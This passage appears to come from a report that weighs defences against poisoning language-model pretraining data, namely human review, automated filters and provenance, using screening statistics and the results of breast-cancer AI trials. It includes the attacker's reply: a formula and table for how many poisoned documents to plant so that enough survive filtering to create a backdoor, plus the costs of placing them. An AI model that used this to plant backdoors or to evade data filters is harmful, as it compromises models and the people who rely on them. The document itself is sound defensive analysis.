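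When poisoned documents are rare, two readers may also tend to miss the same ones. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Wolfe's group found that when targets were rare, a pair of searchers missed as many as the better searcher did alone. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a later laboratory study by Kunar and colleagues in which pairs missed significantly fewer targets in simulated mammograms. It also describes an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind. A developer could likewise ask one reviewer to look for gibberish and give the medical pages to another with medical training.

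A second reader may more than double the work. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that using one reviewer instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%. At that ratio, having two people read every document would take about 730,000 person-years and cost nearly $20 billion.

### The attacker's reply

An attacker who expects reviewers to remove some of the poison can plant more. If the attacker plants n documents and the developer removes a share s, then n × (1 − s) remain. For m documents to survive, the attacker therefore needs:

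n = m ÷ (1 − s)

| Share removed | Documents planted for 250 to survive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 70% | 833 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |

The developer has to catch a larger share if the attacker plants more poisoned documents. To leave only 100, which is too few to create the gibberish backdoor, the developer must remove 60% of 250 documents, 88% of 833 or 96% of 2,500.

Whether the extra documents are an obstacle depends on how much work it takes to place each one. Someone who owns a website and has a language model write the pages could produce 2,500 almost as easily as 250, but someone who writes them by hand would need about ten years instead of one. The extra work is also large if most attempts fail before any reviewer sees them. For the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied, getting 250 into the corpus takes 190,000 attempts. That would rise to about 640,000 if reviewers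 removed 70% of the comments that got through, and to 1.9 million if they removed 90%.

The attacker also has to guess s, since outsiders rarely know how a company filters its data. A guess that is too low may leave too few documents for the backdoor to work, while one that is too high means placing thousands of unnecessary documents where someone could find them.

Random sampling also works better when there are more poisoned documents, though not by much. A sample of a million documents has a 2.5% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents and a 22% chance of including at least one of 2,500. If readers recognise 30% of the poisoned documents they see, their chance of finding any is 0.7% with 250 in the corpus and 7% with 2,500.

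The formula also assumes that the share removed stays the same however many documents the attacker plants. This is roughly true if the documents have nothing in common. If they share a website or a phrase, each additional document gives reviewers another chance to notice the connection and use it to find the rest, and gives software that removes near-copies more to match. Planting ten times as many documents could then leave fewer in the corpus.

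### How far a filter must raise prevalence

Seven rounds of reading would be unnecessary if a filter could first raise the prevalence of poison. For half of the readers' flags to be correct, the documents they receive must satisfy:

prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) = false alarm rate ÷ detection rate

If readers detect 70% of poisoned documents and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones, one document in 15 must be poisoned for half of their flags to be correct. That is 2.7 million times the prevalence in the example corpus. With the favourable rates of 90% and 1%, one in 91 must be poisoned.

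A developer might accept lower precision as long as each reader found one poisoned document in a 40-hour week. A reader gets through about 760 documents in that time, so at a detection rate of 70%, about one in 530 of the documents they read would have to be poisoned. To achieve that, a filter that caught 70% of the poisoned documents could flag at most about one in 110,000 clean documents.

The next table shows the results if the filter and the readers each detect 70% of the poisoned documents they process. Together they find about 122 of the 250 in every row.

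| Filter's false alarm rate | Documents to read | Poisoned share | Person-years | Cost per poisoned document found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 million | 1 in 570,000 | 2,900 | $640,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 1 in 5,700 | 29 | $6,400 |
| 0.0001% | 10,200 | 1 in 58 | 0.3 | $65 |

The outlier detector in the middle case raises prevalence by a factor of only about 30. Software can achieve a false alarm rate near 0.01% on a well-defined task, as Gemini 4 Carbon did in detecting AI-generated text, but no one has shown this for poison in general.

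Higher prevalence should also make readers more accurate. In Wolfe's 2005 experiment, raising the prevalence of targets from 1% to 10% roughly halved the miss rate, to 16%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

But reading the flagged documents never removes more poison than dropping them all. In every row of the table, dropping them all would remove 175 poisoned documents, while dropping only those that readers reject would remove 122. Reading mainly helps the corpus by keeping clean documents that the filter flagged by mistake. With a filter false alarm rate of 0.01%, readers would keep about 950,000 of these, or less than 0.01% of the corpus, for about $790,000. Few developers would pay that for ordinary web pages. Reading is more useful for investigating attacks, because one confirmed poisoned document can reveal the rest of an attack.

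### People working with AI

Reviewers could also see a filter's output while they read. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

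When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

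The AI systems in these experiments are now old. Newer ones are better, so AI is probably more accurate than people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where leaving the decision to a person did harm. Spotting manipulative documents is also more like spotting fake reviews than identifying birds. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments divided the task into parts beforehand, as triage does, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

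Breast screening has produced better results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, while the usual two readers without it detected 73.8%. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) found that AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

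In the study that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and on the riskier images the software also marked suspicious areas. The researchers expected the scores to act on the same bias that makes people miss rare targets. Knowing that cancer was likely would make a radiologist less inclined to dismiss a doubtful shadow, and knowing that it was unlikely would reduce false alarms.

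This doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because the trial compared radiologists with and without AI support and never tested the AI alone. Elhakim and colleagues tested the same version of the software alone. When they set it to detect as many cancers as the first radiologist, it raised more false alarms (3.5% compared with 2.2%). The radiologists were therefore somewhat better than the software, and combining humans with AI tends to help when the humans are better.

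A developer could not expect the same benefit in a pretraining corpus, mainly because doctors know what they are looking for and later find out whether they were right. The software's developers had more than 200,000 mammograms, with over 10,000 cancers labelled from biopsy results. Some of the labels marked cancers that radiologists had overlooked in earlier images, so the software could learn from them. Nobody has a comparable collection of real poisoned web pages, and a filter trained on invented ones may recognise only the kinds its developers thought of.

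In the trial, women whom the radiologists called back had further tests to check for cancer. Among the first 80,000 participants, 28% of those called back in the AI group had it. Cancers the radiologists missed often caused symptoms later or were found at the next screening, so researchers could count them. Reviewers who flag a web page have no comparable test to confirm that it is poisoned, and a backdoor they miss may have no visible effect until someone enters the trigger.

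The cancers were also far more common than poison. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 per 1,000 women in the first report. Among the 1.2% of mammograms with the highest risk, they found 278 per 1,000, about 45 times the overall rate. If a filter raised the prevalence of poison by the same factor, only one in about 880,000 documents sent to reviewers would be poisoned. If reviewers matched the trial's final accuracy on the whole example corpus, they would flag 201 poisoned documents and 150 million clean ones.

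Tumours also don't change in response to screening, whereas an attacker who learns what reviewers look for can plant something else.

### Human review, filters and provenance compared

The costs below are for the example corpus, except the cost of judging websites, which is based on the number of domains in the June 2026 Common Crawl archive.

| Method | Coverage | Planted text it can catch | Cost | Main failure |
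|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | About 34,000 documents per reader per year | Gibberish and odd wording; false claims if the reader knows the subject or checks them | $7.9 billion for one full reading | Readers never reach most documents and accept well-written poison |
| Automated filters | The whole corpus | Gibberish, near-copies, and known phrases or topics | $6,000 to $12,000 for a small classifier; about $270 million for a leading commercial model | Ordinary-looking text passes, and false alarms far outnumber finds |
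| Provenance | Every document with a recorded source | Anything from a rejected website; files that changed after approval | $250,000 to judge the 100,000 largest sites; $84 million for all domains | Trusted sites can carry strangers' text, and records can't show that the original was clean |
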